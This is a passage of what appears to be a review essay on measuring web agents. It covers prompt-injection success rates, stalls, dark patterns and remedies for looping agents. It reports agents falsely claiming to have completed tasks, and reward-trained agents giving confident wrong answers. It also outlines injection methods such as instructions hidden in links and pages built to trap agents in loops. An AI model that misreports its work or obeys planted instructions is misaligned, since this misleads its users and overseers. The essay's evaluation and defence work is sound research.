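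One attack can divert an agent more often than another and still succeed less often. A planted link diverted Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 81.0% of tests but never led to a complete attack. Plain text on the page diverted it in 26.2% of tests and succeeded completely in 7.1%. The link carried the attacker's instructions inside a long web address, and Evtimov and colleagues suggest that the agent's screenshots didn't show the whole address. The agent would then have followed the link without learning what to do next.

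A reader who sees only the partial or only the complete success rate for an attack can easily mistake it for the other. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) cites *WASP* for attack success rates of 16% to 86%, which is the range for partial success. Complete success ranged from 0% to about 17%.

In *AgentDojo*, Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) noticed a similar effect in agents that handled e-mail, banking and travel bookings through tool calls. The more capable models were easier to attack. They attributed this to weaker models often failing to carry out the attacker's task even when the injection worked.

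That pattern no longer holds in general. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026) found that GPT-5.6 Terra used its tools without difficulty, yet only one of 43 attacks on it succeeded. These attacks were fixed in advance, and attackers who adapt to a model do better. In *Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026), an attack trained against the related GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded in 36% of cases.

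### Reaching the attack and being able to act on it

A low attack success rate is evidence of resistance only if the agent encountered the attack and could have carried it out, and neither is certain in a typical test.

In *WASP*, an agent could complete some user tasks without paying attention to the planted text. One task was to comment on an issue, saying that someone was working on it. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) replaced this with a task in which the right comment depended on whether the issue mentioned serious data loss, so the agent had to read the description, which contained the attacker's text.

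Shaw found a more basic fault in an existing benchmark for agents that use e-mail, files and databases. The benchmark's software failed to insert 39 of 43 attack instructions but still counted each run as an attack. Shaw's corrected version doesn't start a run if it can't insert the instruction, and it logs whether the agent opened the file or message containing it. Llama 3.1 8B opened the file or message in 41 of 43 runs but never obeyed the instruction. It also completed the legitimate part of the task in 72% of these runs, so inability to act is a poor explanation for why it never obeyed.

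The earlier figure for this model was 62.8%, because the old benchmark had a second fault that made agents look less safe. It counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used a tool that the attacker also wanted it to use, even if the agent was using it for the user's task. In another benchmark, stalling can have the opposite effect and make an agent look safer.

Another model, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, failed all ten simple tool-use tasks because it wrote ordinary text instead of tool calls. Shaw describes its security as "unmeasurable rather than secure". The security of a web agent that stalls on most pages would be unmeasurable too.

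Shilov and colleagues show that an attack success rate can depend heavily on how evaluators count invalid outputs. They re-tested SecAlign, a method of training models to ignore instructions in untrusted text, in the format that SecAlign's own evaluation uses. The model had to choose the next step after receiving a tool result that contained a planted instruction. In one setting, 95 of its 100 answers were invalid and one followed the attacker. The attack success rate is 1% if invalid answers count as failed attacks, and 20% if only the five valid answers count.

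Five answers are too few to support either figure. In a larger test with 510 cases, where the prompt also reminded the model of the user's task, none of the model's 46 valid answers followed the attacker. When Shilov and colleagues let the model use its normal format for tool calls, the attack success rate on the original 100 cases was 5%. Across all settings in SecAlign's format, 690 of the 921 invalid answers repeated the call for the user's task without adding a next step. The low attack success rates in that format therefore reflect repetition and formatting errors as well as any resistance to the attack. In one of their own experiments, Shilov and colleagues similarly count an answer without a tool call as a failed attack.

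Evidence for a defence is stronger when attacks fail and the agent still does its work. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) tested a defence called PRUDENTIA on *WASP* and counted every diverted run as a successful attack. PRUDENTIA still blocked every attack. The defended agent completed more of the users' tasks than an undefended agent and needed about as many turns, so stalling can't explain the result.

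The picture is more mixed for the defence that Shilov and colleagues developed, which reduces a model's attention to untrusted text. On *WASP*, it cut the attack success rate of Llama 3.3 70B from 7.6% to 1.4%, and the share of user tasks completed under attack rose from 62.4% to 81.4%. On AgentDyn, another benchmark, attack success fell from 18.5% to 1.4%, but the share of tasks completed without any attack also fell, from 33.7% to 18.3%. If attacks had become less successful only in proportion to this loss of ability, the rate would have been

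$$18.5\% \times \frac{18.3}{33.7} \approx 10.0\%$$

The fall to 1.4% is much larger, so the defence probably protected the agent. But some of the improvement may come from the agent becoming worse at its job. This comparison is rough, since the attackers' tasks may need different abilities from the users' tasks.

### A constructed example: two agents at a checkout

The same problem arises in tests of dark patterns, which are page designs that steer visitors into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. In an invented example, researchers give two agents the same 100 shopping tasks. Every site adds insurance at checkout unless the buyer unticks a box. An agent counts as misled if it leaves the box ticked.

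| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Stalled before the checkout | 60 | 10 |
| Reached the checkout | 40 | 90 |
| Misled | 12 | 27 |
| Misled, as a share of all runs | 12% | 27% |
| Misled, as a share of runs that reached the checkout | 30% | 30% |

Agent A looks more than twice as safe by the first percentage but no safer by the second. The first is the right figure for estimating how many of 100 orders would include unwanted insurance if someone used the agent today. But it is a poor measure of how the agent handles a ticked box, and it could rise quickly if a developer fixed the stalls.

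The second percentage may also be skewed, because the runs that reached the checkout may not be typical. Suppose that 50 of the sites are simple and 50 are cluttered, and that the insurance box is harder to spot on the cluttered ones. Agent A stalls on every cluttered site, so all 40 of its checkouts are on simple sites. Agent B reaches the checkout on 45 sites of each kind, and is misled on 6 of the simple ones and 21 of the cluttered ones. On simple sites, Agent A is misled 30% of the time and Agent B only 13%. Both agents still have the same overall rate, because only Agent B's includes the harder boxes on cluttered sites.

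If nothing is known about the stalled runs, the researchers can still give bounds. Let $n$ be the number of runs, $m$ the number in which the agent was misled and $s$ the number in which it stalled before the checkout. The share $\theta$ that would have been misled if every run had reached the checkout satisfies

$$\frac{m}{n} \le \theta \le \frac{m+s}{n}$$

The lower bound assumes that the agent would have unticked the box in every stalled run, and the upper bound assumes that it would have left the box ticked in all of them. The range is 12% to 72% for Agent A and 27% to 37% for Agent B, so Agent A could be much safer than Agent B or much less safe. Testing more sites of the same kind wouldn't narrow these bounds, because Agent A would stall on most of the new ones too.

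These bounds don't include sampling error. Even if the stalled runs were typical, 12 out of 40 would be compatible with a true rate between about 18% and 45%.

The researchers could learn more by comparing the agents only on sites where both reached the checkout, or by starting every run at the checkout with the product already in the basket. The second method gives both agents equal exposure to the checkout, but it also removes the earlier pages from their histories, which might affect how they behave.

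### Do larger models fall for more dark patterns?

In *DECEPTICON*, Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) tested agents on 700 tasks with dark patterns and gave every run two independent scores, one for whether the agent reached the result the user wanted and one for whether the dark pattern worked. A run can count as both successful and misled, for example if the agent buys the right flowers along with a vase that the site added. A run in which the agent avoids the trap but doesn't finish within the 15-step limit counts as neither.

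Dark patterns misled the agents in the main experiment in about 60 to 79% of runs on the 600 generated tasks, compared with 31% for people. Ordinary stalls had little effect on these results. When the researchers removed the dark patterns, the same agents completed at least 98.7% of the tasks.

Stalls could matter much more for another of the study's conclusions, that more capable models are more vulnerable. Cuvin and colleagues compared small and large versions of Qwen2.5-VL, and also changed how many tokens Gemini 2.5 Flash could spend on reasoning. The share of runs with neither outcome is

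$$1 - \text{successful} - \text{misled} + \text{both}$$

The study's overall rates don't give the share with both outcomes, so the last two columns of the table are a minimum and a range.

| Model | Successful | Misled | Neither, at least | Misled, as a share of runs with either outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion parameters | 11.7% | 38.5% | 49.8% | 77–100% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72 billion parameters | 38.6% | 73.7% | 0% | 74–100% |
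| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 256 reasoning tokens | 16.4% | 37.6% | 46.0% | 70–100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 16,384 reasoning tokens | 26.9% | 71.2% | 1.9% | 73–100% |

At least half of the smallest Qwen model's runs achieved nothing for either the user or the designer. Among the runs that had an outcome, the small model may have been misled at least as often as the large one. The near-doubling from 38.5% to 73.7% could come entirely from the large model getting stuck less. The same explanation could apply to Gemini with more reasoning.

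The figures don't rule out a real effect of capability either. In some of the runs with neither outcome, the agent may have noticed the trap, avoided it and then failed for another reason. Cuvin and colleagues also give an example in which longer reasoning did harm. Gemini closed a pop-up for an air fryer with both reasoning allowances, but with the larger one it later treated the pop-up as a hint that the product was good, and bought it. Knowing how often the smallest Qwen model and Gemini with 256 tokens succeed on the same tasks without dark patterns would help settle the question.

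### When stalled runs disappear from the results

Researchers also use web agents to study websites, and a stall can then distort their findings. In *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits*, Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand sent an agent based on GPT-5 to the websites of 456 data brokers, companies that trade in personal information. California gives residents the right to ask such companies for a copy of their data. The agent had to find out how to make a request, go through the form without submitting it, and note any dark patterns along the way.

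The researchers examined 100 of the sites by hand and used them to develop the agent's instructions. In February 2026, they ran the agent on the other 356. The agent's software reported completing 95% of the first group and 89% of the second. After the researchers required the agent to state any problem it met and give evidence, the figures fell to 87% and 79%.

At least 8% and 11% of the reported completions were therefore false, like many of the claims in StressWeb. In some of them, the agent had stopped partway through a form without opening the next page. The verified figures may still be too high, because the check relied on the agent to report its own problems.

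Sun and colleagues sorted the causes of failure into six groups:

| Cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Browser crashes, network problems and timeouts | 26.7% |
| CAPTCHAs and other security barriers | 25.8% |
| Found the form but didn't reveal all of it | 24.4% |
| Couldn't find how to make a request | 10.1% |
| Instructions in an unreadable format, such as some PDFs | 7.8% |
| Faults in the agent's own plans or records | 5.1% |

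The first two groups make up more than half of the failures, and a better model wouldn't necessarily have prevented them. The researchers had decided not to disguise the agent or bypass security checks. An evaluator who labelled a run that ended at a CAPTCHA as a stall would be blaming the model for a barrier the site had put there on purpose. But an agent can also stall at a CAPTCHA, as WebVoyager did, so the log should record both the barrier and what the agent did next.

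The fourth group is the most awkward for the audit because the dark patterns the agent was looking for can cause the failure. Two of these patterns are scattering instructions over several pages and putting them in unexpected places. If either kept the agent from finding the form, the run counted as a failure to navigate and the site dropped out of the results. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this, but they chose the rule because an agent that never finds the form can't tell whether the site or its own search was at fault.

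They calculated how common each dark pattern was from the completed runs only. Among these, 48.6% of the sites in the larger group put up unnecessary barriers, such as demanding a government identity document. The method from the checkout example gives bounds for all 356 sites. With 79% of runs completed, the lower bound is

$$0.79 \times 48.6\% \approx 38\%$$

and the upper bound adds the missing 21%, for about 59%. For "privacy mazes", in which a visitor has to piece together instructions from several pages, the published figure is 20.1% and the bounds are 16% and 37%. The true figure for mazes is probably above 20.1%, since a maze is more likely than most dark patterns to stop the agent from finishing.

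The bounds also assume that the agent classified every completed site correctly. On the 100 sites that people checked, it found about 73% of the privacy mazes but only 40.5% of the cases in which a site hid relevant information.

### Refusals and impossible tasks

An agent may leave a task unfinished because it decided to stop or because it couldn't continue. Removing the suspicious element and running the task again can help distinguish the two. If the agent now finishes, the element caused it to stop, and the agent's written reasoning may indicate whether it was suspicious or confused. If it stops at the same point both times, caution about that element isn't the reason.

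A security filter can also make a capable agent look stuck by blocking actions that the task requires. When Shaw added a second model to review each of GPT-5.6 Terra's tool calls, failures on legitimate tasks rose from four to six out of 52, and the one attack that had succeeded without it still succeeded. The difference is too small to show that the filter caused the extra failures. But it illustrates why Shaw also measures how often the agent completes the user's task during an attack, because otherwise a filter that paralyses the agent would look the same as one that stops the attack.

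In *Weighing the Envelope*, Yuelin Han (2026) separates four outcomes that a single attack success rate combines: the model refuses, it carries out part of the attack, the surrounding software intercepts the attack, or the attack succeeds. An attack can do damage without reaching its final goal. In one experiment where the agent needed a malicious tool to do its job, a warning label on the tool sharply reduced complete attacks, but 76.1% of the runs still involved some local data leakage. An agent that stalls after the first harmful step can do similar damage.

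Impossible tasks cause a different mistake, because the agent appears to have failed when no agent could have succeeded. In the benchmark that Shaw audited, many legitimate tasks referred to files that didn't exist in the test environment. The benchmark recorded the resulting errors as caused by the security filter. Gemma 4 12B had a failure rate of 100%, and an earlier report concluded that the model couldn't use tools. Gemma completed all ten simple tool-use tasks in Shaw's corrected environment.

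In the old results, even agents without a filter had a high rate of "false rejections", which was a warning sign because nothing could reject their actions. Running a test without the component it is meant to measure can expose this kind of error.

### Stalls that a page causes on purpose

A hostile site can also deliberately make an agent stall. *When Bots Take the Bait* describes this as a denial-of-service attack, in which the attacker traps an agent in an endless loop to use up its resources. The user pays for the wasted steps, and the task goes unfinished. The site may not need to plant instructions, since agents already get stuck on unlabelled controls and clicks that have no effect.

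In a security test, a run that ends in a loop is a failed attack if the attacker wanted to steal data, but a successful one if the attacker wanted to stop the agent from working. Some sites also use dark patterns to stop users from finishing a task. A company that makes a subscription easy to start and hard to cancel benefits when a customer gives up or an agent runs out of steps on the cancellation pages.

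Debenedetti and colleagues offer a way to measure such disruption. They record the share of user tasks that an agent completes correctly while under attack, and interpret it as a form of robustness to denial of service. They sometimes report the remaining share as the success rate of "untargeted" attacks. But the models they tested failed more than a third of the tasks even without an attacker, and the untargeted rate includes these ordinary failures. A fairer measure of the harm is the drop in completed tasks:

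$$U_{\text{no attack}} - U_{\text{attack}}$$

Most of the models in *AgentDojo* lost between 10 and 25 percentage points in this way.

When agents complete fewer tasks under attack, they may have stalled, or they may have done what the attacker wanted instead. Shilov and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B completed 53.7% of *AgentDojo* tasks normally and 36.2% under attack, a drop of 17.5 percentage points. The attackers achieved their goals in 23.1% of runs, which could account for the whole drop. To detect an induced stall, an evaluator would also have to count how many runs reached the step budget with and without the attack.

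A log can't establish that a site's operators intended the stall, because a broken menu and a deliberately useless one may produce identical observations. The tests for a stall's cause can identify the part of the page that stops the agent, but evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere, such as differences in how the site behaves for people and for agents. Even those differences aren't conclusive, since ordinary bot protection also produces them.

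### What an evaluation should report separately

Researchers can avoid many of these confusions by publishing the number of runs with each outcome. The next table does this for the two agents at the checkout, with invented numbers for the outcomes that the example didn't specify.

| Outcome | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked by the site before the checkout | 0 | 0 |
| Stalled before the checkout | 60 | 10 |
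| Misled, and completed the user's task | 9 | 20 |
| Misled, and didn't complete the task | 3 | 7 |
| Not misled, and completed the task | 20 | 55 |
| Not misled, and stopped with a reason or asked the user | 2 | 3 |
| Not misled, and stalled after the checkout | 6 | 5 |

Readers can calculate all the earlier percentages and bounds from these numbers, and can see that Agent A completed only 29 of the 100 tasks, compared with 75 for Agent B. For a prompt injection, the rows for misled runs should also separate agents that only started the attacker's task from those that finished it.

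Readers need three more figures to interpret the table. The first is how many tasks each agent claimed to have completed, alongside how many a check of the site's records confirms. The second is how the agents performed on the same tasks without the attack or dark pattern. The third is the step budget, because an agent that stalls before the checkout with 15 steps might reach it with 50.

Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, reviewed 40 benchmarks and found that many score only safety, not whether the agent could do the task. They also compared how four benchmarks ranked 12 models. Agreement was low, with a Kendall's W of 0.10 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), so a model that ranked as safe on one benchmark often ranked lower on another. Some disagreement is expected because the benchmarks cover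 different risks, and the comparison doesn't show how much of it comes from agents that stalled. Li and colleagues propose minimum reporting standards for future benchmarks.

Researchers also need to plan for stalls when they choose the size of a test. Shaw calculates that detecting a fall in attack success from 60% to 35% takes about 62 attacks for each version of an agent, with an 80% chance of finding a difference of that size. If the agent reaches the planted text in only 40% of its runs, as Agent A reached the checkout, 62 exposures would take about

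$$62 / 0.4 = 155$$

runs, and the result would still apply only to the kinds of pages that the agent managed to get through.

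## What gets a stalled agent moving again, and at what cost?

An agent can stop looping without completing more tasks. When Chen and colleagues trained a model to prefer the action that ended a loop, loops became rare but the share of completed tasks barely rose. Conversely, an agent that reads pages more accurately may complete more tasks while stalling as often as before. Most tests of remedies measure only task success, so they give indirect evidence about stalls.

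### Feedback and limits in the harness

A developer can change the harness without a new model or the website's cooperation. Han tested several such changes on the screenshot-based agent whose clicks had landed in the wrong place.

Telling the model when an action had no effect did not help on ten tasks in which the agent had been looping. The harness recorded the page's address, title, number of elements, text length, scroll position and active field before and after each action. If none of these had changed, it sent the model a note with the name of the element under the click and whether it was clickable. The model mentioned the notes in its reasoning but kept repeating the action, and the ten runs used 400 steps in total, the same number as before.

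An inaccurate note can mislead the model. An early version of the harness compared only the main page, so it reported no change after a successful click inside an iframe, and the model abandoned an action that had worked. Han then extended the comparison to the iframe's content.

Error messages can also show the model what to do instead. If the agent tries to select an option that isn't in a dropdown menu, Han's harness returns the menu's available options. The table gives the results of four other changes.

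| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| End the run after six steps without a change | Rescued no task and ended one run that would have succeeded |
| End the run after ten scrolls in a row only if the page has also stopped changing | Recovered two of three tasks |
| Allow up to two page reloads | Recovered two of five tasks and saved steps in two others |
| Raise the limit from 40 to 80 steps | Solved four of eight tasks, up from none or one |

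A rule that only ends a run can save steps, but it can't complete the task. The original scroll rule had ended a run while the agent was reading a long table. Reloading helped because some pages had stopped loading, leaving the agent with nothing to act on. The longer limit explains only part of its result, since two of the four solved tasks took 40 steps or fewer. Han cautions that such small tests, all with one model, indicate only the direction of an effect.

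Han concludes that the harness should enforce limits, because instructions in the prompt did not stop repetition. Han's harness blocks a third reload, for example, and gives the agent the reason. But it has no such limit on ordinary clicks, so an agent could still click a dead button until its 80 steps ran out.

Han also measured repetition directly in one test. A new "fill" action selected a text box, cleared it and typed into it, which should have stopped the agent from entering the same text twice. The agent solved four of ten tasks instead of two and used 12% fewer steps, but it still made six repeated entries, the same number as before.

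### An escalation procedure

A harness can combine these remedies, starting with those that are reversible and use few resources. The harness needs a progress check, which most of the applications in MALVA lacked or implemented poorly. The following procedure starts when an action appears to have changed nothing that matters to the task.

1. Wait two seconds and take a new observation. If the page has changed, carry on as normal.
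2. If it hasn't, allow one more attempt, unless the action could take effect twice, as a payment could. If that fails too, block the action on this page, tell the model why, and ask for a different one.
3. After three different actions have failed, return to the last page on which the task advanced and try another route. Skip this step if going back could undo or duplicate something.
4. If the new route also fails, ask the user one specific question.
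5. If the user doesn't answer, or the answer doesn't help, stop. Report what is complete, what isn't, and where the agent got stuck.

In the hotel example, step 1 would have been enough. In the sales-report example, the agent would click button 41 twice before the harness blocked it. It could then open and close the filter panel with button 42, and click the export button at step 8 of 30. But a download may leave the page unchanged, so the harness would have to report the new file, or it might block the export button even though it had worked.

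The limit on attempts is a compromise. If each attempt fails by chance with probability $q$, the harness allows $r$ attempts, and the task needs $n$ actions, the chance of blocking at least one necessary action is

$$1 - (1 - q^r)^n$$

A limit on repeated attempts can make an agent give up on a control that works. If 35% of attempts fail, as in StressWeb, and failures are independent, the chance of this happening at least once in a seven-action task is 60% with a limit of two attempts, 26% with three and 4% with five. If only 2% of attempts fail, a limit of two is enough, because the chance falls to 0.3%. Each extra attempt wastes a step when the control really is broken. Developers also have to exempt legitimate waiting from the limit, such as checking whether a deployment has started.

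### Remembering failures and going back

After an action is blocked, the agent still has to find a better one. *Navigating the Infinite Dynamic Web Space* (Mo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents HintNavigator, an agent designed to help with this. At each step, one call to a language model updates notes on the pages visited. A second turns the record of past actions and reasoning into a short hint. A third uses the current page, the notes and the hint to choose the next action. In the paper's example, the agent has to count a shop's reviews and wrongly opens "Reports". The hint directs it back to "Marketing", where it finds the reviews.

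With Qwen2.5-72B, HintNavigator completed 36.5% of WebArena's tasks, compared with 28.6% for AgentOccam-J, an earlier agent running on the same model. The researchers also varied the model's input and counted the runs in which the model went back or jumped to another address.

| Information added to the current page | Tasks completed | Runs with backtracking |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and hint | 36.5% | 40.8% |
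| Hint only | 30.1% | 37.0% |
| Notes and the full record of actions | 28.5% | 39.0% |
| Notes only | 27.6% | 12.8% |
| Full record of actions only | 26.4% | 23.5% |

The agent with notes and a full record backtracked almost as often as HintNavigator but completed far fewer tasks, so backtracking alone doesn't explain the improvement. The content of the hint probably matters more. Replacing the record with a short description may also reduce copying, as it did in Gumaan's experiment. With Llama 3.1 70B, HintNavigator's advantage over the agent with notes and a full record was smaller (27.2% against 24.4%).

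The study didn't measure how often agents stalled across all runs. Counting backtracks wouldn't measure this either, because an agent cycling between two pages also backtracks. Mo and colleagues sorted 100 failed runs by hand and put at least 19 in a category that includes looping through pages already visited. The method needs three model calls per step, compared with one for a simpler agent.

### Learning a website in advance

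An agent has less to discover during a task if its software already has a record of the site. WebChallenger, Hwang and colleagues' agent, explores each website once before attempting any tasks. It clicks each distinct control, up to a set limit, and records whether the click opened a page or revealed a menu. During a task, the agent can then read what a menu contains before opening it. The software also removes actions that would do nothing, such as selecting an option that is already selected.

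WebChallenger, using an open model with 32 billion parameters and a small vision model, completed 56.3% of tasks in WebArena and 51.0% in Online-Mind2Web. OpenAI's computer-use agent scored 58.1% and 61.3%, and a standard agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 36.2% on WebArena. These scores measure task success rather than stalling, and they don't isolate the effect of WebChallenger's memory, because the agents use different models and WebChallenger also reads pages and fills in forms differently.

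This kind of memory might only partly solve the sales-report problem. It would record that button 42 opens a filter panel, but it might miss the controls for reloading and exporting, since neither opens a page or a menu. Exploration is also risky on a live account, where clicking every control could send a message or delete a record.

### Subgoals and training

Explicit subgoals give an agent a measure of progress that doesn't depend on whether the page changed. In one WebArena task, the agent must locate the Pennsylvania college where the series *The Chair* was filmed. Wang and colleagues divide this into two subgoals, finding the right Wikipedia page to identify the college and then finding it on a map. An agent that opens ten pages about other films has changed the page ten times but completed neither subgoal.

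However, subgoals are too unreliable to use as a strict test. Wang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write subgoals, then compared subgoal completion with the final results. Of the runs that completed every subgoal, 79% succeeded. But 40% of successful runs had missed at least one, often because there was another valid route or the checker made a mistake. A harness that stopped every agent with a missing subgoal would therefore stop many that would have succeeded.

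Wang and colleagues therefore used subgoals as an additional signal in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Normally, a web agent receives a reward only if it completes the whole task, so it gets little information about which of its 20 or 30 actions helped. Their method, MiRA, trains a second model to predict how far a run has progressed, from 0 to 1. If a task has three subgoals and a successful run completes the first at step 2 and the second at step 6, the correct prediction rises evenly from 1/3 to 2/3 between those steps. The agent's reward at step $t$ is

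$$r'_t = r_t + \alpha\,[P(s_{t+1}, g) - P(s_t, g)]$$

Here $r_t$ is the ordinary reward for success, $P$ is the predicted progress, $s_t$ is the run so far, $g$ is the goal, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the bonus. If later rewards aren't discounted, the bonuses over a stretch of steps add up to the change in $P$ from start to end, so a loop that leaves $P$ unchanged earns no net bonus. The prediction may be less accurate inside a loop, because the second model learned only from successful runs, where the correct value rises at every step.

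The researchers trained the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model and tested it on the 165 tasks of WebArena-Lite. It completed 6.4% without training, 30.9% after imitating demonstrations, 35.1% with an earlier reinforcement-learning method called WebRL, and 43.0% with MiRA. Without the progress bonus, MiRA scored about 35%, so the subgoals account for most of its advantage over WebRL. On the full set of 812 tasks, MiRA scored 30.4% and WebRL 24.0%. With Llama 3.1 8B, the difference between the two methods on WebArena-Lite was only 2.4 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

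Wang and colleagues also found that the stall rate fell from about 33% after imitation to about 21% with MiRA. They don't make clear whether these are shares of all runs or only of failed runs. If they are shares of failed runs, stalls fell from about 23% to 12% of all runs, which is a similar improvement.

At the same time, the share of runs in which the agent stopped with a wrong result rose to about 31%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to training that heavily rewards successful endings, which encourages agents to finish even when unsure. They consider finishing this way better than getting stuck. That is a reasonable view of an agent's technical development, but a user may prefer a visible stall to a wrong answer that looks complete.

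### Agents that finish but are wrong

*When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026) shows how large this problem can be. It tested agents on questions that required several facts from different pages, such as a request to list every Angry Birds animated series from 2022 to 2024. The agents searched and read pages through tools instead of clicking. The next table compares the original model with the reinforcement-trained version that finished most often. The first four rows convert the study's percentages into numbers of runs out of 150.

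| Outcome | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Fully correct answer | 33 | 50 |
| Incomplete or wrong answer | 43 | 94 |
| No answer | 74 | 6 |
| Total answers | 76 | 144 |
| Runs with a search loop | 36 | 25 |
| Runs that ended early with a partial answer | 16 | 39 |

After training, the agent gave 68 more answers but only 17 more fully correct ones. The share of its answers that were fully correct fell from 43% to 35%. Many of the additional answers contained some correct facts, and the average score for individual facts rose from 0.25 to 0.45.

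The fall in loops also depended on the training data. Two other versions, trained on a larger share of human-checked tasks, looped in 42 and 43 runs, more than the original model. Longer histories didn't solve the problem. Raising the history limit from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens increased the best model's completion rate from 96.0% to 99.3%, but its score for individual facts fell slightly.

The training reward partly explains the rush to answer, because it included points for a well-formed answer and productive tool use as well as for correctness. In one run, the agent got nothing right but still earned a reward of 0.8, more than it would have for giving no answer. In the Angry Birds task, an agent that found two of seven items received 0.78 for correctness, because the scoring accepted loose matches.

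Whether a guess is better than stopping depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose a completed task is worth $V$, stopping costs $C_s$, and a wrong action costs $C_w$. Acting is worthwhile on average only if the probability $p$ of being right satisfies

$$p > \frac{C_w - C_s}{V + C_w}$$

Suppose an agent gains 10 points for success and loses 1 for stopping. If a mistake in looking up opening hours loses it 5 points, it should act when it is more than about 27% sure. If a mistake in sending money loses it 200, it should be about 95% sure. A single reward for finishing doesn't account for this difference. An agent that stalls less may also reach more planted instructions and be able to carry them out, so its developer should repeat the security tests after fixing the stalls.

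### Asking a person

Asking the user can prevent a harmful guess, but it works only if the agent asks at the right time and the person can help. In *OS-Kairos*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained an agent for phone apps to rate its confidence in each action from 1 to 5 and to ask for help when the rating is below a chosen threshold. GPT-4o produced the training ratings by comparing the agent's proposed actions with its own.

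On 50 tasks on real phones, the underlying agent succeeded at 26%. *OS-Kairos* reached 32% with GPT-4o as the helper and 70% with a person. GPT-4o could add little because it completed only 36% of the tasks on its own. The agent and the person together took 265 steps, compared with 359 for the agent alone and 229 for people alone. This suggests less wasted effort, but Cheng and colleagues didn't count stalls.

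Just over 70% of the requests for help came at steps where the agent needed it, so up to 30% were needless. Raising the threshold increased both success and the number of interruptions. The tests covered only phone apps, so tasks on websites might need different thresholds.

Predicting when a user will want to step in is harder. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, the study in which people took over from looping agents, recorded 20 people completing 400 web tasks with an agent. Some users let the agent work almost entirely alone while others stepped in often, and the groups also differed in whether they returned control afterwards. Users also stepped in for many reasons besides stalls, such as to add a preference they had forgotten to mention.

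The researchers trained models to predict these interventions and scored their timing from 0 to 1, with penalties for false alarms before the right step. Always asking scored 0.151 and never asking scored 0. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 0.293 without special training, and the best trained model scored 0.303. That model classified 85.3% of steps correctly. A rule that never asks would be equally accurate, because users intervened at only 14.7% of steps. An agent that asked at every step would have interrupted needlessly about 85% of the time.

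In a follow-up, 16 participants used an agent that asked for help only when such a model predicted an intervention. Their ratings averaged 36.8% higher than those of the earlier agent. But 12 of the 16 hadn't used the earlier agent, and the comparison measured satisfaction, not stalls or task success. A harness can detect many stalls without predicting a user's preferences, so a request for help after a failed recovery may be easier to time well. The request still needs a time limit, since a user who leaves the agent to work alone may not answer.

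### Changing what the agent operates

Software can also remove many of the steps where an agent could get stuck. *From Imperative to Declarative* (Wang, Li and Chen, 2026) tested this with Word, Excel and PowerPoint. To make every slide blue, an agent normally needs six clicks through menus and panels. With their system, the model names only the controls "Blue" and "Apply to All", and the software finds the route to them. For a scrollbar, the model gives the desired position instead of dragging and checking repeatedly.

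Adding this system to an existing agent, UFO-2, raised its success rate by 29.6 percentage points, from about 44% to 74%, and reduced the number of steps by 43.5%. About 81% of the remaining failures came from misunderstanding the task or the content, not from operating the controls. The researchers didn't report a stall rate. The system relies on a map of the program's controls, which would be harder to maintain for a website that changes often. It also relies on accessibility information, so buttons without labels in that information could remain a problem.

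Jiang, Xi and colleagues (2026) propose in *Position* that websites offer typed actions, or "web verbs", which are functions with named inputs, a structured result and a documented effect. An agent could request directions from a map site with one call that gives a start and a destination, instead of finding and filling in the boxes. If the function fails, it can return a reason, and the agent can choose another function or go back to clicking. With a function for exporting a report, the sales-report agent would not have had to deal with three nameless buttons.

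The researchers wrote such functions for more than ten websites, and their agent completed all of more than 100 test tasks. They describe only two comparisons with an agent that clicks, and neither involved a stall. In one, the agent had to rank hotels by their total distance from several museums, but the clicking agent measured a single route through all the museums. These cases support the claim that typed actions help an agent carry out the right calculation, but they provide little evidence about how often it would get stuck.

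A typed action can also hide a failure. The published function for Google Maps operates the ordinary page with a script. If it finds no route after waiting, it returns "N/A" as the distance, with no explanation. An agent that didn't check for this could pass the missing value into its ranking. The script also depends on the page's current layout, so someone has to repair it when the site changes.

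In 2025, Lù and colleagues argued more broadly for interfaces designed for agents. They want these interfaces to follow common standards, give agents only the information they need, and let users pause or redirect a task. They deliberately offered no prototype, so there are no results to compare. WebMCP, a proposed browser standard, would let a website provide functions that an agent can call directly.

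All these proposals for websites depend on someone building and maintaining the functions. Jiang and colleagues argue that site owners will do so if enough customers use agents, and that outside developers can start by writing scripts for common tasks. They accept that unusual tasks will still require clicking and that some sites have little reason to help automated visitors. For example, a company that makes subscriptions hard to cancel is unlikely to offer a function for canceling them.
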